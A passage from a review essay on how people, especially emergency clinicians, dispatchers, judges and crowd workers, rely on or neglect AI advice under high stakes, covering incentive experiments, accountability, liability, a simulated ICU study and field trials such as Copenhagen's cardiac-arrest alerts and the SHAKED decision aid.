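2. After a bad outcome, others judge a decision partly by whether it agreed with the AI.
3. High stakes make blame more costly.
4. Deciders therefore move towards whichever choice is easier to defend.

Depending on the setting, a doctor worried about blame may defer to an AI because overriding it would look reckless, or reject its advice because following a machine would look lazy. Doctors may also defer without weighing blame at all. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can weaken users' sense of moral agency and responsibility.

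RAIR and RSR can help distinguish these possibilities. Better checking should raise both. Deferring to the AI to avoid blame should raise RAIR and lower RSR, and rejecting its advice for the same reason should do the opposite. An experiment that reports only over-reliance can't distinguish better checking from blanket refusal, because both reduce it.

### Larger payments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the argument about effort on 114 crowd workers, using their hardest mazes. Each participant earned 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. Participants agreed with wrong advice less often when they could earn 50 cents, but a line showing the AI's route reduced this over-reliance more than the higher pay did. On the scale of the statistical models, the effects were 2.47 (interval 1.72 to 3.36) for the line and 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) for the pay. Because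 everyone experienced both rates, the contrast may have made 50 cents seem more generous than it would have alone.

A rough calculation shows how such a bonus could change behaviour. The maze AI was wrong 20% of the time. If a 20-second check catches four-fifths of the errors, it raises the chance of a right answer by 16 percentage points, which is worth 8 cents at the higher bonus and about a sixth of a cent at the lower one. Participants in the maze studies earned base pay of about $12 an hour, or 7 cents for 20 seconds, so the check is worth making only at the higher bonus. If the AI were wrong 1% of the time, the bonus would have to exceed $8 to justify the same check.

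A patient's life is worth far more than $8, but checking an AI's output in an emergency department takes time from other patients, some of whom may be getting worse. High stakes therefore increase both the benefit and the potential harm of checking, and a physician who checks every output of a very reliable AI could do more harm than good.

Small penalties can make people more careful, but not careful enough. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants answered questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong. Participants could always say they did not know.

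In one experiment, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". The researchers reminded them of this before every question. Among people who could consult the AI, the payments reduced requests for advice from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six and raised the share of right answers from 11% to 16%. The share of "I don't know" answers rose from 2% to 8%, but it was 41% among people who had the same payments and no AI. Those with the payments and the AI lost an average of about 6 cents per question, and would have lost nothing if they had always answered "I don't know".

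The participants had no obvious way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI, so consulting it was reasonable. But the experiment measures whether people say they don't know, which most reliance studies leave out. A physician who doesn't know can order another test or call a senior colleague, and an AI that makes doctors less willing to do so could cause harm even if it seldom leads them to abandon a correct diagnosis.

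One experiment suggests that higher stakes can increase over-reliance. In *Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2025), 52 crowd workers diagnosed an invented bone disease from 40 X-rays of creatures made of blocks. They first worked alone, then saw the same X-rays with advice from an AI that was right on 28 of them. For one group, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other, the disease was life-threatening and the bonus was £4.50, but earning it required higher accuracy.

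The group with higher stakes spent longer on each diagnosis with the AI, and was wrong more often when the AI was wrong. Its median RAIR was 0.67, compared with 0.61 in the other group, and its median RSR was 0.33, compared with 0.42. Deference to the AI would produce this pattern, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.51 for RAIR and p = 0.054 for RSR).

Participants probably did not defer to the AI to earn more money. Copying all its answers would have made them right 70% of the time, which was enough for part of the smaller bonus but none of the larger one. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to verify their own judgements and deferred under pressure, perhaps to spread the responsibility. Yet both groups gave the task a median importance of 5 out of 5. The story about a deadly disease may therefore have had little effect, and the stricter accuracy target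 may have unsettled people instead.

Johnson also concludes that participants with higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, but the published estimates suggest that decision time made almost no difference to how often they deferred. In the low-stakes group, an increase of one standard deviation in decision time multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer by 3.09. In the high-stakes group, the multiplier was 0.32 times that, or about 0.99.

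### Why extra effort may not help

People offered much larger payments can work harder and still make the same mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi standard tests of biased reasoning, without AI. They randomly assigned each student a maximum bonus of either $1.30 or $130, which was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

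Students with the larger bonus took about 40% longer. Their errors fell significantly in only one of six tasks, a set of trick questions with tempting wrong answers. Even with $130 at stake, error rates ranged from 40% to 90% across the tasks. Before seeing the results, 68 researchers and students with training in experimental economics predicted that the larger bonus would improve performance by an average of 25%.

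Two of the tasks involve reasoning that AI advice also requires. One tested anchoring, the tendency that may explain why the order of advice matters. Another asked about a woman with a positive mammogram, when 1% of women screened have cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Her chance of having cancer is

(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 7.8%

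People typically give a much higher figure. The problem would be the same if the positive result were an alert from an AI. A doctor who doesn't know how to weigh an alert against the rarity of a disease won't work it out just because a patient's life depends on it. But doctors may have learned from experience how often such alerts are false, which the students had no chance to do.

These results suggest why higher pay helped in the mazes and not with the X-rays of block creatures. People who try harder in a maze find the AI's mistakes, but with an unfamiliar disease they may only become more aware of how unsure they are. The experiments differed in other ways, but this explanation fits the earlier evidence on ease of checking. It also implies that clinicians have an advantage over crowd workers wherever they have been trained in what to check.

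### Accountability

Having to explain themselves may motivate people differently than a bonus does. The students in the flight simulation described earlier took part for course credit, so their errors had no consequences for them. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on that experiment, Skitka writes that nearly a quarter of the students with the automated aid followed all six of its wrong prompts, and only one followed none. Students followed wrong prompts this often even though they believed, on average, that the aid was correct only 82% of the time, below the true figure of 94%.

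Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, then made some students accountable for their performance in a similar simulation. Those accountable for overall performance or decision accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong prompts. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) cites the same effect, noting that accountability reduces automation bias but more knowledge of AI does not. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students the researchers had made accountable.

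The same approach failed with professionals. Mosier and colleagues imposed accountability on some of their pilots and found no significant effect on performance. But the pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable.

Professional pilots already answer to their airline, their regulator and their passengers, so an experimenter's instructions may add little accountability. If so, studies of students overestimate how much a hospital would gain by making doctors more accountable. The difference among the pilots does not show that feeling accountable prevents errors. The researchers looked for it after the experiment, in a sample of only 25, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments.

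How an organisation holds people to account probably matters as well. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring in which reminding users that they were responsible for the final decision did not help. People can ignore such a reminder without consequence, whereas someone who expects a supervisor to ask for reasons has to have some. A hospital tick-box in which doctors confirm that they take responsibility for the decision is closer to the reminder in the hiring study than to what Skitka and colleagues tested.

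### Blame and liability

People who expect blame need to guess how others will judge them. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 American adults to imagine they were jurors. Each read about a physician whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. An AI had recommended either standard or unusual treatment, and the physician had either accepted or rejected the recommendation.

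When the AI recommended standard treatment, jurors were more lenient towards a physician who accepted the advice than one who rejected it. Rejecting an unusual recommendation and giving standard treatment instead brought no clear protection of this kind. These results suggest that a doctor who wants to avoid blame has a reason to follow AI advice that matches normal practice.

The risk of being held liable for a missed diagnosis gives radiologists a stronger incentive to defer to AI. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), mock jurors were more likely to hold a radiologist liable for overlooking an abnormality on a scan if an AI had spotted it than if the AI had missed it too. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to report whatever the AI flags, including false alarms.

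Professionals may also worry about their reputation with patients. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot and watch a technician carry it out. Some technicians worked without AI, some had an AI that monitored the scan automatically, and others asked an AI for help. Participants gave lower ratings to technicians who made an error, even though the technicians always corrected it and completed the scan. They rated technicians with automatic monitoring as more expert than those who worked alone or asked the AI for help. A technician who wants to look expert might therefore avoid asking an AI for help.

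Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with an earlier study of academic advising, where mistakes matter less. They found no systematic difference in how much an error damaged the expert's ratings. This is weak evidence that higher stakes leave blame unchanged, since both samples were modest.

All three experiments measured observers' opinions. Physicians act on the reaction they expect, which may be quite different, and they may not know how jurors treat AI. The experiments therefore support the second step of the argument about cover, that agreement with an AI affects blame, but they do not show that physicians change their decisions because of this effect.

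### A simulated intensive care ward

Researchers at Imperial College London made the patient's outcome feel more real without endangering anyone. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) had 38 intensive care physicians do a round of six simulated patients with sepsis. Each patient was a mannequin that the physician could examine. The room had a working monitor, paper charts and a nurse, played by a researcher.

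Physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw advice on a screen and chose again. They also said whether they would stop a machine from automatically carrying out the AI's recommendation. The researchers had written all of the advice. It was unsafe for two of the six patients, which meant that the recommended dose of one or both treatments was far too high or far too low.

| | Unsafe advice | Safe advice |
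|---|---|---|
| Number of decisions | 76 | 152 |
| Physician would stop the recommendation | 83% | 29% |
| Physician wanted a second opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |
| Average change in fluid dose (ml per hour) | 40 | 80 |
| Average change in vasopressor dose (mcg per kg per minute) | 0.08 | 0.01 |

According to the paper's abstract, physicians rejected 92% of the unsafe advice. That figure includes cases where a physician did not stop the advice but wanted a second opinion, on the assumption that a senior colleague would have stopped it. Physicians let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, and asked for a second opinion on about seven of those. They asked at roughly the same rate about unsafe advice in general, so they do not seem to have been more likely to seek help when they were about to miss an error.

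Answers to the question about stopping the AI may also overstate how well physicians resisted it, because a physician can refuse to let the AI give a dangerous dose and still move their own dose towards it. Unsafe advice changed physicians' vasopressor doses much more than safe advice did, partly because the unsafe doses were so extreme. The influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly when measured by weight of advice. The physicians most influenced by unsafe advice did tend to ask for a second opinion, which might have limited the harm.

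Stopping 29% of safe recommendations would matter more with a reliable AI. If 1% of its recommendations were unsafe and physicians behaved as they did here, then out of every thousand recommendations they would stop about eight of the ten unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones. They might also miss a larger share of the errors if the AI rarely made any. Some of the "safe" recommendations stopped in the study may have been poor, since physicians disagreed widely about the right doses.

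Unsafe advice made these physicians more willing to seek help. They wanted a second opinion for 40% of patients before seeing any advice and for 57% after seeing unsafe advice. In the film quiz, by contrast, access to AI almost eliminated "I don't know" answers. The physicians had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so a strange recommendation could alert them that something was wrong. The quiz participants often had no answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

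*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) covers the 19 physicians from this experiment whose eye movements could be recorded. Physicians looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (pauses of the gaze) compared with 704 when it was safe. They did not look significantly more at its explanations, although the sample was too small to rule out a difference. Festor and colleagues add that unsafe advice did not lead physicians to look again at the chart or the monitor. Physicians may have been able to reject an extreme dose just by comparing it with their own plan, but a subtler error might have required another look at the patient.

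The realistic setting let the researchers observe behaviour that a written vignette would miss. After some of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to persuade the physician not to stop the AI. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, gave in. On a real ward, a colleague could instead point out an AI error that the physician had missed.

But the patient was a mannequin, no other patients were waiting, and physicians had as much time as they wanted. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. Like the trauma experiment, the simulation put no one at risk and had no low-stakes group for comparison. The nearest comparison is the same team's earlier vignette experiment, in which AI advice changed fluid doses about as much as safe advice did in the simulation. The measures differ slightly, but the results give no sign that a realistic room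 makes doctors much less open to influence.

### Courts and child welfare

Judges and child welfare staff also use algorithmic advice in decisions with grave consequences, and researchers have studied them at work. In a related online study, *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) asked Mechanical Turk workers to predict whether defendants would fail to appear in court or be arrested again before trial. Workers who saw an algorithm's risk score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone. They also responded to the scores differently by race, which raised their risk predictions for black defendants and lowered them for white ones.

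Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied judges in Virginia who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with high scores and shorter ones to those with low scores. But the judges appeared to use the scores less over time, and there was no robust evidence that the scores reduced reoffending.

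The judges often departed from the scores to be lenient towards young defendants, who have a high risk of reoffending. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less to blame. This leniency looks like under-reliance only when the judges' decisions are measured purely as predictions. The crowd workers only had to predict, but the judges also had to decide what was fair. An online study of prediction could therefore be correct about how people use a score and still not predict how a judge will use it.

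Bail decisions are closer to the online task because they depend more directly on prediction. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. High stakes and legal training evidently do not guarantee good overrides, and an average across judges would hide the few who overrode well.

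Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines their decisions when a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. If they had only wanted to protect themselves from blame, following the score would have been easier.

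A "wrong" score here means one that differed from what the software should have calculated, so the result does not show that the screeners made the best decision for each child. It also does not show that the stakes made them careful, because they could consult the caller's account and the family's records, while Green and Chen's participants had only a short description of each defendant. The studies also have no common measure of how often each group overrode the scores, because the crowd workers estimated probabilities, the judges chose sentences or bail, and the screeners decided whether to investigate.

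## AI advice in working emergency services

Emergency services combine conditions that the four premises treat separately: trained staff, little time, and patients who may die because of a mistake. *Early Insights Among Emergency Medicine Physicians on Artificial Intelligence* (Shy, Baloescu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 658 American emergency physicians in late 2024 and early 2025. About a fifth had AI decision support from their hospital, and 4% reported AI tools for triage. The respondents were only about 2% of the members of their professional college, and physicians with strong views on AI may have been more likely to reply.

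Studies of how staff use these tools with real patients are less common. The review *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* covers 20 studies, only eight of which took place in live or prospective settings.

### What hospital records show

Researchers in working hospitals mostly use data that hospital computers routinely record, such as how often staff override the AI, how long patients wait for treatment and how many die. These records seldom include the clinician's answer before seeing the AI's advice, which is needed to calculate RAIR and RSR.

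The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that staff reject, is a poor measure of how well they use AI advice. Suppose an AI makes 100 recommendations, 90 of them correct, and staff override 20. They may have rejected all ten wrong recommendations and ten correct ones, or accepted every wrong recommendation and rejected 20 correct ones. They may also have never looked at the AI's recommendations and happened to agree with 80 of them.

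Waiting times and deaths matter more to patients, but they are even less direct measures of reliance because they also depend on free beds, laboratory delays and how ill the patients were. Some advice never enters the hospital's records. In the survey by Shy and colleagues, 31% of physicians used AI tools from outside their institution's systems, most often language models such as ChatGPT.

Staff can record an initial judgement even in a busy department. In *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence* (Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians deciding where an older patient should go next noted in the electronic record whether they would be surprised if the patient died within six months. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a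 larger study at seven hospitals that compared the judgements of more than 500 nurses with an AI's predictions of who would need admission. Adding the nurses' judgements did not make the AI's predictions significantly more accurate. Both studies compared staff with a model, but to measure reliance, researchers would also have to show staff the model's prediction and record whether they changed their minds.

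### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

A randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre provides the clearest evidence of how staff respond to AI advice in real emergencies. When someone's heart stops, a bystander can start chest compressions immediately, but often only if the dispatcher recognises the cardiac arrest and explains what to do. The dispatchers were nurses and paramedics with six weeks of extra training.

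Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, used software that analysed each call live and updated the probability of a cardiac arrest every second. When the probability passed a threshold, the software either showed the dispatcher an alert or only recorded it, at random. Dispatchers could ignore an alert, but if they accepted it, they had instructions to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician immediately.

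Over 16 months and 169,049 calls, the model on its own detected 85.0% of confirmed cardiac arrests, while the dispatchers recognised 77.5%. Yet the alerts changed very little. The table covers only confirmed arrests that the model had detected.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Number of arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Dispatcher recognised the arrest | 93.1% | 90.5% |
| Average time to recognition (minutes) | 1.71 | 1.70 |
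| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 64.8% | 61.9% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. A rough interval for the difference in recognition runs from 1.6 percentage points worse with the alert to 6.8 points better.

One reason is that the alerts came too late to add much. Dispatchers who saw an alert recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds later, and those whose alert was hidden did so 22 seconds after it would have appeared. Most were evidently about to recognise the arrest from the conversation anyway.

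Dispatchers also had little room to improve, because those without alerts missed only 9.5% of the arrests that the model had detected. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the size of the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, which dispatchers could not have reached even if they had followed every alert.

The hidden alerts partly make up for the missing first answers, because they show how often dispatchers would have missed these arrests unaided. The share they missed was 9.5% without the alert and 6.9% with it. If a correct alert never caused a dispatcher to miss an arrest, alerts corrected about

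(9.5 − 6.9) / 9.5 ≈ 27%

of the misses. This is a rough equivalent of RAIR for the whole group. It is close to the RAIR of the trauma clinicians who watched filmed vignettes (23%), but the interval runs from no benefit at all to about 57%. The low figure fits the prediction that hurried staff keep a first impression, although the trial had no unhurried dispatchers for comparison.

False alarms may explain why dispatchers ignored some correct alerts. About 82% of the alerts concerned calls in which nobody had a confirmed cardiac arrest, so dispatchers had reason to doubt each one. Staff can also develop *alert fatigue*, which means they stop responding to alerts after seeing too many, especially too many false ones. The number of alerts alone is an unlikely cause here, since dispatchers across the entire centre saw only about five a day. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial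 Intelligence?* points out that the tool also gave no explanation for its predictions. A dispatcher who had heard that the patient was breathing could not see which part of the call had triggered the alert.

Whether the dispatchers were wrong to ignore alerts depends on the consequences of sending unnecessary ambulances. If they had followed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses, or about 28 for each additional arrest. That would have increased the number of ambulances dispatched by 2.7%. A service with spare ambulances might think this worthwhile, but a service that is short of them might leave other patients waiting.

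The trial's main result doesn't measure over-reliance, because Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts after randomisation. They report that dispatchers sent less than a full response in 35.5% of the calls with false alerts, but this figure combines shown and hidden alerts. Some of the calls that did get a full response presumably involved another serious emergency that justified it. If dispatchers sent full responses more often when false alerts were shown than when they were hidden, the difference would measure how far the alerts misled them.

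### Triage in American emergency departments

Triage software can give its advice before the nurse has settled on an answer. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes one such tool. The tool uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint and medical problems to estimate three risks: needing intensive care or dying in hospital, needing emergency surgery, and needing admission. It converts these into a recommended urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The recommendation appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with a plain-language explanation, and the nurse can assign a different level.

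Taylor and colleagues evaluated an AI triage tool of this kind in working emergency departments. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reports that nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and that patients moved through the department faster. The clinical software company iatroX gives figures for an evaluation at three sites with 174,648 visits. After the sites introduced the tool, the share of critical care patients whom staff identified rose from 78.8% to 83.1%, and the median time from arrival to a first care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

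The share of critical patients whom staff missed fell by about a fifth, from 21.2% to 16.9%. This looks like a modest but useful effect of advice on real decisions. It is weaker evidence than the Copenhagen trial because it is an association, and other changes in staffing or patients could have contributed. Nurses can also identify more critical patients simply by assigning more people to the urgent levels, so one would need to know how many patients with minor problems also moved up.

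The share of cases in which nurses depart from the recommended level is another override rate, so it would not settle how much they rely on the recommendation. Because the recommendation arrives within seconds, some nurses may see it before they have chosen a level. The online experiments suggest that time pressure increases reliance on the AI in this AI-before arrangement. A nurse who accepts a recommendation that is too low may leave a very ill patient in the waiting room. The reported improvement could easily hide such errors. If the tool helped nurses find 50 critical patients but led them to overlook 10 others, the figures would show only the net gain of 40.

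### A decision aid that doctors stopped opening

At Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel, emergency physicians can consult SHAKED, a decision aid built on several large language models. It analyses patients' data in real time and suggests diagnoses and treatments. According to the American Technion Society's *A New Era of Emergency Medicine*, the system's developers said it had shortened the time needed to admit patients by an hour and the wait for a specialist's opinion by 25 minutes.

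A controlled evaluation published in *Nature Medicine* found much smaller benefits than the developers reported. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes the evaluation, which followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency units, one with SHAKED and one without. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units. Specialist consultations took 9.4 minutes less with SHAKED, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The developers' figures and the evaluation's do not measure exactly the same things, but the evaluation is more credible because it had a comparison unit.

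The advice seems to have been good, since expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate. But physicians' use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks, and the odds that a physician opened it fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, interval 0.62 to 0.83).

That hourly decline adds up quickly. If physicians opened SHAKED for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, the odds would be 1.5. After eight hours they would be

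1.5 × 0.72⁸ ≈ 0.11

which means that physicians would open it for about 10% of patients. Using the ends of the interval instead gives anything from 3% to 25%.

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue. That is plausible, but hours on shift don't measure fatigue or time pressure. Physicians near the end of a shift may need less advice because they are finishing work on patients they already know. The fall over four weeks could also reflect fading novelty, or physicians learning that the suggestions, even when appropriate, rarely differed from their own plans.

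Online experiments mostly miss this behaviour because they display the advice whether or not the participant wants it, so RAIR and RSR describe what people do with advice they have seen. If physicians open an AI for only some patients, the overall result depends on both how often they look and how they respond to the advice. Suppose their RAIR is 0.65 whenever they look. They would correct 44% of the mistakes that the AI could have helped with if they looked in 68% of the relevant cases, and about 20% if they looked in 30%. Not looking also protects them from the AI's errors. With an RSR of 0.65, in cases where the AI is wrong, they would give up about 24% of their right answers if they looked 68% of the time and about 11% if they looked 30% of the time.

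The calculation assumes that physicians open the AI at random, but here their odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations. If physicians seek advice mainly when they are unsure, they may lose fewer of the AI's benefits than the falling rate suggests, but they may also be most willing to accept its errors at those times.

*Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* tested mock alerts on acute care staff, who wanted, among other things, to be able to opt in. But the decline in SHAKED's use shows how clinicians can gradually stop using an optional tool without anyone deciding to reject it.

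Shahar Shelly, the neurologist who developed SHAKED, warns of the opposite problem: doctors' ability to think without help may deteriorate (Shahaf, 2026, *בני אדם טועים יותר*, "Humans Make More Mistakes"). Shelly proposes leaving one step of each decision for the doctor to complete. This resembles the cognitive forcing designs that reduced over-reliance in online studies but that participants disliked. In a department where use has already fallen to 30%, an extra step might reduce it further.

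### A second reader for chest X-rays

A *second reader* gives its opinion after the physician has looked at an image. Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026), in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, tested AI in this role with 231 physicians who worked in Turkish emergency departments. A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung and kill a patient if doctors miss it. The researchers' hospital already used the software routinely, but the study was an online simulation with stored X-rays, so it resembles the earlier experiments on clinicians more than it does the Copenhagen trial.

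Each physician judged 20 X-rays, half of which showed a pneumothorax. They said whether they saw one, looked at the same image with the AI's marking, and then said whether they would order a CT scan, which gives a much clearer picture. For the images with a subtle pneumothorax, physicians initially said they saw none 339 times. After seeing the AI's marking, they said they would order a scan in 211 of those cases (62%).

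These physicians seem to have been far more willing to use correct advice than the Copenhagen dispatchers or the trauma clinicians were. This may be partly because ordering a scan is a way to check the AI, so a physician who still sees nothing on the X-ray can order one without accepting that the AI is right.

But the survey's wording makes the size of the effect uncertain. Physicians could not answer that the AI had persuaded them to order a scan, and their answers before and after seeing the AI's advice contradicted each other in 30% of cases. Physicians who recognised a pneumothorax were not first asked whether they would order a scan, but the researchers counted them as not intending to. Those who later said they had already planned to order one therefore appeared to have changed their minds. When the researchers excluded contradictory answers, the rise in scan orders fell from 18.6 percentage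 points to 5.1 across all images, and from 35.2 to 18.6 for the subtle cases.

Physicians' opinions again did not match their behaviour. About 80% thought AI could reduce unnecessary CT scans, but the physicians ordered more CT scans after seeing its output. In the full analysis, orders rose slightly even when the lungs were healthy.

Cırıl and colleagues used only images that the AI had classified correctly, so their results cannot show how physicians respond to its errors. A false alarm might lead to a needless scan, which would expose the mistake. But if the AI missed a subtle pneumothorax on an X-ray, an unsure physician might decide against the scan that would have revealed it.

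### What a stronger AI changes

*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the best-known emergency AI study of 2026, did not test how physicians use advice. It first appeared as a preprint, and *Science* published it in April 2026. In one part, two physicians and OpenAI's o1 model read the same records of real patients from a Boston emergency department and listed possible diagnoses. Other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them.

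Medical Brief's *AI beats doctors in Harvard emergency triage diagnosis trial* reports that, with only the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it for 67% of the 76 patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians. With more information, o1 reached 82% and the physicians 70% to 79%, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Brodeur and colleagues wrote in the preprint that their study "reflects only model performance". They also noted that emergency decisions are often more about how urgently to treat patients and where to send them than about their exact diagnosis. A physician who cannot name the cause of a patient's chest pain may still be right to admit them.

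In another part of the work, physicians with GPT-4 scored 41% on written cases, GPT-4 alone scored 42% and physicians without it scored 34%. Wei Xing, quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, suggested that these scores might reflect doctors deferring to the AI without realising it. But the similar averages for GPT-4 and the physicians using it are weak evidence of deference, because the two could have earned their points on different questions.

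Even so, a more accurate AI changes how much it matters when physicians reject correct advice or follow wrong advice. Suppose physicians are right 52.5% of the time at triage, the average of the two in Boston, and their errors are independent of the AI's. Suppose they also make both kinds of mistake with advice, with a RAIR of 0.25 and an RSR of 0.65. The table gives the results for 1,000 patients.

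| AI accuracy | Physician's mistakes that correct advice fails to change | Right answers given up for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 67% | 239 | 61 |
| 80% | 285 | 37 |
| 95% | 338 | 9 |

As the AI improves, under-reliance does more harm because the AI is right in more of the cases that physicians get wrong. Over-reliance does less harm because physicians have fewer wrong answers to accept. Physicians who always copied the 95% accurate AI would replace a right answer with a wrong one in only about 26 of 1,000 cases. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, so hospitals that buy a system now may well have stronger models to choose from.

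The assumption that the physicians and the AI made errors independently is doubtful, since they worked from the same records and some of the same patients were probably difficult for both. Overlapping errors would equally reduce the number of physicians' mistakes that the AI could correct and the number of their right answers that it could put at risk.

Counting cases also leaves out how much harm each one does. Nine missed heart attacks may matter more than 338 wrong diagnoses of minor illnesses. Xing noted that the *Science* paper had no analysis of which patients the AI misdiagnosed. If the remaining errors fell mostly on elderly people or those who did not speak English, over-reliance could be rare overall and still dangerous for those patients. Physicians might also be less likely to notice such errors as the errors became rarer.

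### Why neglect is easier to see

The field evidence so far shows more clearly that AI advice arrives late or goes unused than that staff rely on it too much. Dispatchers in Copenhagen gained little from alerts that came shortly before they would have recognised the cardiac arrest anyway, and physicians in Haifa opened SHAKED less and less often. Ashiq, Munir and Yousaf (2026), in *Clinical Applications, Opportunities, and Implementation Challenges of AI in Emergency Medicine*, warn that extra clicks, poorly timed alerts and the lack of a clear next step can add to staff workload without improving care.

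Some systems avoid being ignored by starting an action themselves. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes an alert system for hospital inpatients that called the emergency response team automatically. The team responded more often, and fewer patients died. The review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* also finds a clear distinction between AI built into clinical routines and passive alerts. It includes a study of decision support for pneumonia in which patients' odds of dying within 30 days were 38% lower. These results suggest that good advice can help patients if someone acts on it. But when software calls the team directly, the result gives little evidence about whether staff can tell right advice from wrong.

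Neglect is also easier to detect from computer records than over-reliance. A computer can record that a physician dismissed an alert or never opened a window. When a physician accepts wrong advice, it records only the agreement, and someone has to establish later that the advice was wrong.

The studies here had little chance of detecting that kind of error. Blomberg and colleagues excluded false alerts from their main analysis, and Cırıl and colleagues showed physicians only correct output. Reviewers found one inappropriate suggestion among the 100 they sampled from SHAKED, so a four-week evaluation would have contained few errors for physicians to follow. The triage figures combine patients the tool helped staff find with any it led them to miss. Together, these studies give good reason to think that emergency services staff often neglect AI advice, but they provide almost no evidence that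 over-reliance is rare.

A hospital could measure both by hiding the AI's advice for a random share of patients, as the Copenhagen computer did, and including cases where the advice was wrong in the analysis. Patients whose advice was hidden would need to be no worse off than under existing care. If staff made the same mistakes as the AI more often when they saw its wrong advice than when the computer hid it, the difference would show how many of those mistakes the advice had caused.
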